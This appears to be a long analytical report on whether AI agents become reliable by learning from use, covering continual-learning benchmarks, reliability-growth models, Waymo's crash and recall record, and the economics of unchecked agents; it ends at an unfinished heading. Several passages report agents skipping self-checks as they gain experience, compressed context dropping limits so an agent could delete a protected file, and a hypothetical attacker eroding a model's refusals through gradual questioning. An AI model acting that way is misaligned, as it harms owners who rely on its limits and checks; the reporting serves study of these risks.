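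Each agent also did the same tasks without any memory of the earlier ones. If its average score is r₁ with memory and r₀ without, and the maximum is r_max, its normalised gain is

g = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

For example, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has improved by 15 of a possible 60 points, a gain of 25%. This measure doesn't count skills that a strong model already had.

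Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history kept in the context had the largest gain, 25.4%. Systems designed to manage memory generally did worse. When the same model kept a notepad instead, its gain fell to 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a written playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and was the most expensive system to run. More capable models didn't necessarily learn better, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history, less than Sonnet 4.6. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and none of the systems updated its weights.

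Even a perfect learner might fall short of the maximum score, because it has to do the first tasks before it has learned anything. A gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that an agent learned a quarter of what it could have. Still, the best system learned almost nothing in three of the six fields. Its clearest gains were in sales forecasting and monitoring radio signals.

Results on the database questions hint that experience makes agents more reliable. The best system's score often dropped to zero without memory but stayed above a minimum level with it. Experience helped mainly by preventing complete failures. But Asawa and colleagues average five runs and don't report how often an agent succeeded at the same question in all five.

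*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests agents on longer and more realistic work. Each of its 120 jobs consists of five linked assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. In one job, the agent compares two versions of a computer chip's design, then diagnoses a fault, repairs it, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. Assignments have an average of about 27 requirements, all of which the agent must meet. The agents worked through all 120 jobs in a fixed order and could carry notes from one job to the next.

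Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 42.2% of the assignments with one submission. When it could try again after feedback on a failure, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 28 jobs. The median improvement across all combinations was 5.3 percentage points.

That improvement shows the effect of feedback and a second try, not what agents learned from earlier jobs. To measure learning, the researchers would have to compare agents that keep their notes with agents that lose them before each job. They describe this comparison, but their main results don't include it. They also don't report success on repeated attempts at the same job, or retest agents on earlier jobs to check what they have forgotten.

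Even the 5.3 points are uncertain, because the two conditions were separate runs. One combination, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw harness, did slightly worse with the second chance than without it. Grading is another source of error. The AI grader agreed with human judgements on 96.9% of requirements, so if its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one requirement in about 58% of assignments with 27 requirements. A single wrongly rejected requirement is enough to fail good work, though many of the grader's errors wouldn't change the result because the agent would have failed the assignment anyway.

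### Notes, weights or both?

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, from November 2026, directly compares the two ways of learning. It uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with about 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings. The agent fixes bugs in one code library, organises files and other personal data through apps, measures temperatures in a simulated laboratory, and repairs database queries. The researchers score the agent on each task before it learns from that task, so any gain must come from experience of other tasks.

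The agent learns through context by rereading complete records of its past attempts. It learns through weights by training a LoRA add-on, using either reinforcement learning or self-distillation. The table gives the average success rate across the four settings and five task orders. Where the researchers tried several methods of choosing which records to keep, the table gives the result for the best method.

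| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context | 49.4% |
| Past attempts and self-distillation | 49.0% |
| Past attempts and reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Putting past attempts in the agent's context gave by far the largest gain from a single method, but the gain varied by task. Success rose from 15.6% to 53.2% in the laboratory but only from 28.5% to 32.7% on database queries, where reinforcement learning alone did slightly better.

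Adding reinforcement learning to the best context method raised average success by 2.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between task orders. Another context method kept both failed and successful attempts and stopped adding records once it reached its limit. Adding reinforcement learning to that method raised success by 6.3 points, with an improvement in all 20 combinations of setting and task order.

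These agents got far more practice than most deployed agents would. They tried each task 16 times per round for two or three rounds, 32 or 48 times in all, and received a grade for every attempt.

The researchers ran every task 16 times, which was enough to measure consistency, but their main results report only averages. Individual examples show that consistency can improve or collapse. In one task, the agent has to split last month's electricity bill among roommates and request the money. Without learning, the agent succeeded in 6 of 16 attempts. With past attempts in its context, it succeeded in 10. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to all 16, but adding self-distillation instead lowered it to zero. In the recorded attempt, the self-distilled agent mistook the user's siblings for roommates.

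*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* notes that in the CLaaS experiments by Fallah and colleagues, updating weights worked better than learning in context when the task was to follow instructions designed to be difficult. So the advantage of learning in context in the four settings may not apply to other kinds of work.

In the small grid games used by Dong and colleagues, every model did better after training on its own lessons than with those lessons only in its context. The researchers tested models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 128 held-out maps and averaged the results over ten randomized runs. Success rose over successive rounds of play and training. By the third round, the smallest model's answers were also about 70% of their original length, so it solved the games with less reasoning.

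They are among the few to test an unrelated ability, general instruction-following, and it held up. But they report average success, so it isn't clear whether the models solved the same maps every time.

Evidence from a live product has the same gap. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on programmers' own corrections at Tencent Cloud, and users then accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%. An acceptance rate doesn't show whether the model would give the same programmer a good suggestion twice.

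### How experience makes agents worse

An agent can learn something false from experience. In one sequence from Asawa and colleagues, agents had to find patterns that held across several disease studies, each with its own misleading correlations. No system found these patterns, though experts had judged them learnable. The agents seem to have mistaken the misleading correlations for real effects. Dedicated memory systems also stored overly general rules, which an agent may then apply to cases where they don't hold. For example, a bookkeeping agent might see a customer pay two invoices late and store the rule that the customer always pays late.

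*Learning on the Job* tried to prevent this by limiting what its agent could save. The agent couldn't save notes during a conversation, when it might be confidently wrong. If it failed and received no correction, it could record what to avoid but not its guess about what was right. These precautions depend on reliable feedback at the end of each task, which many workplaces don't provide.

A true lesson can also go out of date. Halfway through the database questions, Asawa and colleagues renamed the tables and changed some of the formats, which made part of what the agents had learned wrong. Agents often stuck to mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, whereas an agent with no memory would have looked at the tables again.

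Some agents had the opposite problem and lost useful lessons when conditions changed. Asawa and colleagues measured how much experience helped on the first task after each change, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no benefit on those tasks, and nearly all their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept the most benefit from earlier experience, but it was slower to learn the new conditions.

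Summaries can lose lessons too, as Patel complained. *Learning on the Job* cites work by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts in it and silently dropped limits on the agent's behaviour. Missing facts may slow an agent down, but without those limits it could delete a file that its owner had told it to leave alone.

The clearest harm from changing weights appeared in the file-organising tasks in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, where self-distillation alone lowered success from 57.7% to 44.8% and the agent submitted more wrong answers. The agent was training on the same kind of task, so this isn't catastrophic forgetting. The study's main results don't cover general abilities, and Asawa and colleagues tested no system that changes weights. There is therefore little controlled evidence on how much a leading model would forget if it trained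 continually on its daily work.

Agents can also check their work less as they gain experience. In the database-repair tasks, agents that reread their past attempts increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to test them. By the last task in one sequence, the agent without learning ran a query first in all 16 attempts, while the experienced agent did so in none. Both failed every time because the grader required the rows in an order that the task hadn't specified, so the missing checks made no difference here. But skipping checks removes a chance to catch mistakes, which matters most on long tasks.

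The same habit can save time without doing harm. An experienced agent doesn't need to reread the instructions for an app that it used yesterday. But the habit causes problems when the agent also stops checking things that differ between tasks. With reinforcement learning added, the agent resumed many of these checks while still skipping unnecessary ones. The researchers suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards what works on the current task, but they haven't shown that the extra checks made the agent succeed more often.

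### Why a test at release says little

If an agent keeps learning, a test before release describes only the agent that existed that day. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, point out that current testing assumes that a model gives the same range of answers to the same request, whoever asks and whenever they ask. For an agent that learns, the answer also depends on an internal state, which includes its notes, its context and any changes to its weights. If x is the request and z is that state, the probability of an answer y is

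p(y | z, x)

A release test measures an agent's reliability in its starting state. Each customer's agent then has different experiences and moves to a different state. Its own answers and actions also affect what it experiences next, so small early differences can grow.

Agents with the same weights can perform very differently depending on the experience they can draw on. Mistral Large passed 6.4% of attempts at the banking tasks without notes and 28.9% with Sonnet 5's notes. Results can also diverge when the experiences come from the same set of tasks. In the simulated laboratory, the agent without learning scored between 13% and 18% in five runs with different task orders. When it kept recent successful attempts in its context, it scored 57% in one run and 24% in another. The runs also differed in other random choices, so task order may not explain the whole spread. Experience helped in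 every run, but a company that tested one copy of this agent would have had a poor idea of how the next would perform.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also worry that models will learn things nobody meant to teach them. In one of their hypothetical cases, a medical assistant learns from sympathetic conversations and becomes worse at protecting patients' privacy. In another, an attacker uses a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions to wear down a model's refusals. Their real examples mostly involve models that developers deliberately trained, such as one that began to mention goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. These examples show that training can have strange side effects, but not how often they would arise when an agent learns from ordinary work.

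They propose two kinds of test. Before release, developers would run many copies of the agent through different simulated histories and record how each one ends up behaving. After release, a monitor would predict where an agent's behaviour is heading and raise an alarm before it gets there. Today's monitors can't do this without changes, because developers calibrate them on the released version of the agent. As the agent changes, they may miss new kinds of failure or flag things the agent has since learned to do properly.

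Testing every agent after every change would be more direct, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible when agents change often and differently for each user. Detecting a small drop in success takes roughly 2,300 test tasks per version. If a developer had 10,000 customers and each customer's agent learned something new every day, the developer would have to run about 23 million test tasks a day.

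## How quickly do failures disappear as use accumulates?

Learning from use removes common failures quickly and rare ones slowly. Engineers have seen this in machines and software for decades, and their usual rule of thumb is that cutting the failure rate to a tenth can take a hundred times as much use. Self-driving cars have the longest public record of AI working without a person in control. Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that advantage has barely grown over the last hundred million miles.

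### Why the last failures take longest

Suppose the invoice agent starts work with three groups of faults.

| Faults | How often each one causes a failure | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 common faults | Once in 1,000 invoices | 1% |
| 100 uncommon faults | Once in 100,000 invoices | 0.1% |
| 1,000 rare faults | Once in 10 million invoices | 0.01% |

Someone fixes each fault the first time it causes a failure, and every fix works. After 5,000 invoices, almost all the common faults have appeared, and the failure rate has dropped from 1.11% to about 0.11%. The next tenfold drop takes until about invoice 500,000 and requires a hundred fixes instead of ten.

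Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the same explanation for the diminishing returns they saw repeatedly in software tests. In one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, as testers fixed more faults. That improvement took nearly twelve times as much testing.

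Some faults are so rare that a single user will probably never meet them. Littlewood and Strigini cite Edward Adams's 1984 study of large IBM software systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. If 5,000 computers ran such a program all year, each of these faults would cause about one error a year among them, and fixing it would make almost no difference to any one customer. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from a small number of common faults that users found early.

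### Duane's model

In the 1960s the engineer J. T. Duane found a regular pattern in how equipment improved during development. According to a guide from the Safety and Reliability Society, SaRS, his data covered hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. Let C(t) be the number of failures so far divided by the total use so far, t. Duane's model is

C(t) = K t^(−a)

K sets the starting level of the failure rate, and the growth slope a sets how fast the rate declines. Total failures are K t^(1−a), so the current failure rate is (1 − a) K t^(−a), which declines by the same proportion as the average rate, K t^(−a).

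Cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes 10^(1/a) times as much use, which is 100 times as much if a is 0.5. In that case, an agent that failed on 1% of its first 10,000 jobs would fail on 0.1% of its first million and 0.01% of its first hundred million. The total number of failures would still rise, from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000.

Small differences in the slope greatly change how much use it takes to reduce failures. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range in industry. At 0.6, a tenfold fall in the failure rate takes about 46 times as much use, and at 0.3 it takes more than 2,000 times as much. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* lists slopes from 0.24 to 0.65 for various types of equipment. The two figures for the command and control system that Littlewood and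 Strigini discuss imply a slope of about 0.53.

These slopes come mostly from development programmes in which people look for the cause of each failure and redesign the product, so use alone wouldn't produce them.

The improvement may also stop. A NASA paper, *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, objects that Duane's model assumes failures keep declining throughout a test, when the decline more often ends. Another NASA paper, *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, proposes a simple alternative, in which a short period of early failures is followed by a constant failure rate. If that describes AI agents better, a curve fitted to their first months of improvement would predict later gains that do not happen.

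### What a flawless record proves

Once failures are rare, an owner also has trouble telling whether they have gone. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. If the system's underlying failure rate is constant, the observer should put its chance of running for a further time t without failing at

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

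An agent that has made 1,000 payments without a mistake has a 50% chance of making the next 1,000 without one, but only a 10% chance of making the next 9,000 without one. To be 99% sure that the next 1,000 will have no mistakes, its owner would first need to see it make 99,000 without one.

Littlewood and Strigini quote a much stricter requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By their formula, an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to expect an even chance of another billion failure-free hours. Other evidence, such as a long record with very similar products, can shorten this period. But they find that this evidence would have to be extremely strong, and that software makers rarely have it.

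Every fix also makes the software's earlier record weaker evidence of its reliability, because the fix might introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to trust a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without failure. Cursor's live training produced a new version of Composer about every five hours, so no single version ran long enough to build up much of a record.

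The software-safety researcher Bishop is more optimistic. He argues that makers of critical software can justify stronger safety claims by taking into account that they fix faults once failures reveal them. If engineers fix every fault after the first failure it causes, the product can't fail more times over its life than the number of faults it started with. But someone has to notice the first failure and fix the fault before it causes another, which is difficult when thousands of copies are running with the same fault.

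### What carries over to AI agents

Agents' common failures should also disappear first, if somebody notices and corrects them. But agents differ from aircraft generators in ways that could make their failures decline faster or slower.

One lesson can prevent a whole class of failures. If the invoice agent learns to check each customer's current record instead of copying the last invoice, it will also get the code right when other customers' codes change later. In the example with three groups of faults, a few lessons like this could remove many rare faults before anyone encountered them, so the failure rate would fall faster than if faults were fixed one at a time.

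An update can also create new failures, as happened when Composer learned to make broken tool calls. Duane's model describes only the net result of fixes and new failures, so it can't predict when one bad update will undo months of improvement.

Agents' failures are also harder to notice and to retest. A broken generator stops, but an invoice filed under the wrong code looks much like any other. Because agents are inconsistent, one successful retest is weak evidence that a fix worked. An agent that fails a task on one in ten attempts will pass a single retest 90% of the time even if the fix did nothing.

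Little data on agents is available to compare with Duane's curve. When Claude Sonnet 5 received corrections on the banking tasks in *Learning on the Job*, its failures fell between the first and fourth attempts at a slope of about 0.27, near the bottom of the range for machines. But four attempts are far too few to establish a power law, and the agent was repeating the same tasks.

Patel suggested in December 2025 that an agent's gains from deployment might follow a power law in the number of copies at work. He expects each of the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see something very important that the others had missed. This is one reason he expects no runaway leader.

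He offers no data or exponent, but Duane's model can illustrate such a law. With a slope of 0.5, a company with twice as many copies as its rival would have about 29% fewer failures, and one with ten times as many would have about 68% fewer. The larger company's advantage would grow much more slowly than its number of copies.

Counting copies can also overstate how much they learn. A million copies working for one day put in as much time as a thousand copies working for nearly three years, but the million would all make the same mistakes before anyone could correct them, and they might never see a year-end audit. How much additional copies learn also depends on the job. A consultant's work may hold few surprises after the first thousand projects, whereas in scientific research even the millionth copy might find something new.

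### Waymo's record

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025). They had passed 400,000 by February 2026, after a year in which the company's rides tripled to 15 million (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026). In September 2026, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to regulators' figures in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

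Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. The table shows how much lower Waymo's crash rates were than human drivers' as its total mileage grew.

| Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | Airbag crashes | All injury crashes | Source |
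|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 85% fewer | – | – | eWeek |
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer | Waymo |
| 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | Waymo (2026) |
| 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | Waymo |

Duane's model with a slope of 0.5 would have predicted that an 82% reduction at 170 million miles would grow to 86% at 271 million, but it stayed at 82%. Each row includes all the earlier miles, so the newest miles were about as safe, relative to human drivers, as the older ones. Pedestrian crashes followed a similar pattern over a longer period. Waymo had 92% fewer than human drivers in the study of 56 million miles and has 93% fewer now, whereas the model would have predicted 96%.

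Part of the explanation may be that Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where its advantage over human drivers was only 48%. Better software can do little to stop another driver from running into the back of a robotaxi. This would leave a minimum crash rate that learning could not remove, as in the NASA paper's simple model. Waymo has also moved into new cities, where its cars meet unfamiliar conditions. The mileage also excludes miles driven with a person at the wheel, when many of the common failures may already have disappeared.

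The apparent steady improvement in the serious-injury column could be entirely luck, because there have been very few such crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three, where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could easily be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The evidence comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is stronger than the evidence for a trend. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites two independent analyses that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. However, the human benchmark excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

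### A failure corrected across the fleet

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo discovered this through its own monitoring, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The recall covers software released on or after 20 August, which suggests an update introduced the fault.

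The cause was a feature meant to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, according to Waymo's explanation quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025). A car that had stopped for a school bus could therefore drive past it to get out of its way. In Austin, one car did so just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

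Waymo changed the software in its 5 November release and had updated its fleet of more than 3,000 cars by 17 November. A human driver who learns this lesson makes only one car safer.

But Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an investigation in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it was fully in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

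Waymo's cars have also failed in other unusual situations as the fleet has grown. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Evidently, many such failures can occur even when the overall crash rate is low.

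### Engineering and Karpathy's nines

The recalls suggest that Waymo's corrections depend heavily on people. When an empty robotaxi drove into a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps for all 3,791 vehicles the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). After at least 13 cases of cars driving into closed freeway construction zones, Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on a solution, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). This restriction prevents failures on freeways but doesn't improve the cars' freeway driving.

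In these cases the fleet supplied the experience, and people decided how to respond. Some of the permanent fixes may have involved training a model on examples from the fleet, but the public accounts don't show how much came from training and how much from engineers redesigning the system. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that a company can use a fleet's experience to fix its product, but much weaker evidence that AI agents will become reliable by learning on their own.

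Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI development at Tesla, said in an October 2025 interview with Patel that each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much engineering work as the last. Going from 90% to 99% adds one nine, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds another. Each removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. This is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, and he didn't present measurements to support it.

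His rule sounds more hopeful than Duane's model, in which each nine takes a hundred times as much use as the last if the slope is 0.5. Both can hold if use grows fast enough. If total use doubled every year, a new nine would arrive about every seven years, because that is roughly how long use would take to grow a hundredfold. Once the fleet stopped growing, each nine would take longer to reach than the last. Keeping the work per nine constant also requires engineers to fix many rare faults at once, since in the invoice example the second nine took ten times as many separate fixes as the first.

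Neither rule implies a threshold beyond which progress suddenly speeds up. If any mistake ruins the whole task and Karpathy's rule holds for each step, each equal amount of work makes the tasks an agent can finish about ten times longer, which is fast but steady growth. Under Duane's model with a slope of 0.5, an agent would need four times as much experience to double the length of the tasks it can finish.

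## Would more reliable agents be used more, and would that speed up their learning?

As agents become more reliable, businesses will probably give them more work, which will give them more to learn from. But this cycle would speed up on its own only if use rose very sharply with reliability. If the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of total use, each halving of the failure rate would have to more than quadruple the rate at which agents receive work. Nobody has measured well how much use rises with reliability, partly because agents also became cheaper as they improved.

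### When it pays to leave an agent unchecked

Suppose an agent charges $5 for a task that a person does for $100. If the agent succeeds with probability p and an unnoticed failure costs L dollars, leaving it unchecked is cheaper than paying the person when

5 + (1 − p)L < 100

The agent can therefore fail on at most 95/L of its tasks. If a failure costs $300, it has to succeed about 68% of the time. If a failure costs $10,000, it has to succeed about 99% of the time. These figures assume the person never fails. If she also fails on 1% of the tasks where a failure costs $10,000, the agent only has to succeed on about 98% of them.

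Cheap checking greatly lowers the reliability an agent needs. In the table, a $10 check catches 90% of failures, and a person then redoes those tasks for $100 each.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure | Success needed without checks | Success needed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 68% | 29% |
| $1,000 | 90.5% | 55% |
| $10,000 | 99% | 92% |
| $100,000 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Businesses can make heavy use of agents that fail often. Luu jokes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that when an agent does something that would get a person fired, he responds by starting a thousand more. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the acceptable error rate is low but not zero even for an agent that shops with its owner's credit card.

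### Would many tasks cross the threshold together?

Each task has its own reliability threshold, so total use jumps only if many thresholds lie close together. A company might have 1,000 kinds of task whose failure costs run from $100 to $1 million, with 250 kinds in each tenfold range. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would make unchecked use worthwhile for about 250 more kinds, as would raising it from 99% to 99.9%. But if 600 of those kinds had failure costs close to $5,000, unchecked use would become worthwhile for nearly all 600 at about 98%.

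*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how evenly AI improves across different kinds of work. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of how well 41 language models did written tasks from the workers' own fields. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the share of leading models' answers that a manager could use without edits rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across all the models, the success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long.

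Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI improves gradually on many tasks at once, rather than suddenly on a few at a time. That makes a jump in ability less likely, but use could still jump. If models succeed at similar rates on many tasks, and failures on those tasks are about equally serious, gradual improvement could bring them all past the reliability threshold within a short time. The study didn't measure how serious failures were. It also graded single written answers, whereas an agent has to complete many steps.

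If the trend continued, leading models would succeed on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. That would be high enough to use them without checking their work where a failure costs $300, but not where it costs $10,000.

### Jobs made of linked tasks

Thresholds could also bunch together because tasks depend on one another. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas points out that nobody wants a cook who follows only most of the steps of a recipe. Economists call production with this kind of dependence O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Michael Kremer introduced the model in 1993.

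Suppose a job has five linked tasks, and an agent succeeds at four of them 99% of the time and at the fifth 60% of the time. It gets the whole job right 58% of the time. Raising its success rate on the four good tasks to 99.9% brings the rate for the whole job to only 60%, but raising the weak one to 99% brings it to 95%. If the agent must get the whole job right 90% of the time to be used unchecked, a person has to stay in the process until the agent improves at the weak task, and then the agent can take over all five at once.

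*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job whose overall quality is the product of the quality of each task. The worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may adopt several tools together even when the technology improves smoothly. The model also gives a reason to keep people, because they can spend more time on the tasks they still do. Suppose a worker has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of her day she spends on it. If she splits the day evenly, the combined quality is 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). If a machine does one task at a quality of only 0.4, she can spend the whole day on the other, and the combined quality rises to 0.4. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can put more care into strategy.

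People may also keep doing tasks that a machine could do because the practice helps them with the rest of the job. A bookkeeper who files invoices herself learns which ones look odd. According to the model in *Workflows and Automation*, automating the first few tasks in a group linked in this way therefore adds little output, and automating the rest adds more. The gain is larger if the machines also learn by doing and can cover more tasks than any one person.

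Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show how a jump can happen even when a person still checks the result. In their model, AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the last one. If the check fails, the AI starts the chain again. If each check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the chain takes an average of

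t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

of the person's time. A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt still needs only one check.

In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 6 minutes for a step that is hard for AI and 8 minutes for one that is easy for AI, and checking the easy step takes 4 minutes. (The model has no units, so the minutes are for illustration.) The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. When α is below 0.5, the person does both steps in 14 minutes. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the person saves time by giving the AI only the easy step, and the total falls to about 10.3 minutes. Above 0.92, the AI does both steps, and the person's time falls to 4 minutes as α approaches 1. Raising α from 0.92 to 1 therefore saves about 6.3 minutes, compared with about 3.7 minutes for raising it from 0.5 to 0.92.

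At 0.92, the amount of work the AI does jumps, and so does the benefit of making it even more reliable, but her time doesn't drop suddenly.

A step that AI often fails doesn't always need a person, though. In another example, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, but giving it all three still takes the least human time. That arrangement takes 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever, person or AI, needs less human time for that step alone. The AI needs about four attempts on average, so this works only if failed attempts do no harm and the final check catches them.

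Demirer and colleagues find some support for the model in records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps that AI performs tend to be consecutive, and AI is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. But the records cover only one period, so they don't show use jumping as AI improves. The order of the steps also affects how many of them a firm gives to AI. In one example, a firm gives AI two of four steps when the easy ones are next to each other, but none when the same steps alternate between easy and hard. Companies that organise the same work differently would therefore cross their thresholds at different times, so total use would rise more smoothly.

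### Joining learning to use

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when more use and more reliability would feed each other fast enough to accelerate. Let U be the total work agents have done, and R their reliability, measured as the average number of tasks per failure. Suppose that, in suitable units,

R = U^a

dU/dt = R^b

The exponent a is the growth slope from Duane's model, and b measures how strongly the rate of use responds to reliability. Putting the first equation into the second gives

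dU/dt = U^(ab)

If ab is 1, total use grows exponentially, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. If ab is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if ab is above 1, each takes less time. The table shows examples where a is 0.5.

| b | Rate of use when failures halve | Time for each doubling of total use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles | 41% longer than the last |
| 2 | Quadruples | The same as the last |
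| 3 | Rises eightfold | 29% shorter than the last |

So b has to exceed 2. For machines, a usually ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, and b would have to exceed about 3.3 at the low end of that range and about 1.7 at the high end.

If an agent saves $95 on each task and fails once in R tasks, it can work unchecked wherever a failure costs less than 95R dollars. For b to equal 2, there would have to be a hundred times as much work with failure costs below $10,000 as below $1,000. That might hold over a short range, if many tasks have similar failure costs or one unreliable step holds up many jobs, but it seems unlikely to hold over several successive tenfold improvements in reliability.

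The model also assumes that the agent learns equally well from every task. But if a company lets its invoice agent work unchecked, the bookkeeper stops correcting it. The agent then does more work but may learn less from each invoice, so *a* could fall just as use increases rapidly.

Even explosive growth would eventually stop. A company has only so many invoices, although lower prices can bring in new customers. Computing capacity may also run short. Fortune (2026) describes an economist's argument that computing power would be scarce even after AI could match human skills. It would go first to the work that matters most for economic growth, and people would keep some jobs that weren't worth the computing power to automate. Agents can also run out of new things to learn, since they learn almost nothing from an invoice much like the last million.

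### How strongly does use respond to reliability?

A naive estimate of b can easily exceed 2. In Mertens and colleagues' results for 90-minute tasks, the failure rate fell from about 40% to 30% over fifteen months, so reliability rose by a third, from 2.5 to 3.3 tasks per failure. If the rate of use had tripled over the same period, the naive estimate of b would be about 3.8.

But prices were falling too. Tunguz (2026) estimates in *The AI Colander* that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold each year, which would be roughly eighteenfold over fifteen months. If use rose by just 30% each time the price halved, the price drop alone would triple use, and the true b could be zero. The cost of a finished task may have fallen less, since an agent working through many steps needs far more computing than a chatbot giving one answer.

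Spending on AI has grown. Mowshowitz's October 2026 round-up gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. In December 2025, Patel compared AI companies' revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, and estimated that the earnings were about 10,000 times larger. They are now only a few hundred times larger than Anthropic's revenue alone. But revenue also depends on prices, new products and how many people are trying AI for the first time, so it doesn't show what customers paid for.

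Retention is a better guide to whether people keep using agents once the novelty wears off. Tunguz puts it between a mobile game's and a social network's, and Mowshowitz calls retention for agents "okay but not great". But a customer who switches to a better agent lowers the first company's retention, even if she uses agents as much as before. Neither assessment separates people who left because the agent failed from people who found a cheaper product or had nothing for the agent to do.

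Use can also grow without much change in reliability. Waymo tripled its rides in a year, partly by putting more cars in more cities, while its safety advantage over human drivers hardly changed.

Shopify's trial of a new Sidekick agent is closer to a fair test, because the old and new agents worked in the same product at the same time. Merchants switched on the new agent's workflows less often, and price and novelty probably don't explain the difference. This suggests that users respond to quality. But Shopify didn't report how often each agent's workflows failed, so nobody can calculate b from the result.

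Patel gives a reason to expect a much stronger response later. He thinks companies would adopt truly human-like agents faster than they hire people. Such an agent could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a manager could order another copy of one that had already proved itself, whereas hiring a stranger is risky. He attributes slow adoption outside programming mostly to today's models lacking the necessary abilities. However, his argument concerns agents that can do a whole job, so it is of little use for estimating how much more work a company would hand over if its agent improved from 98% to 99%.

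### Would one company pull ahead?
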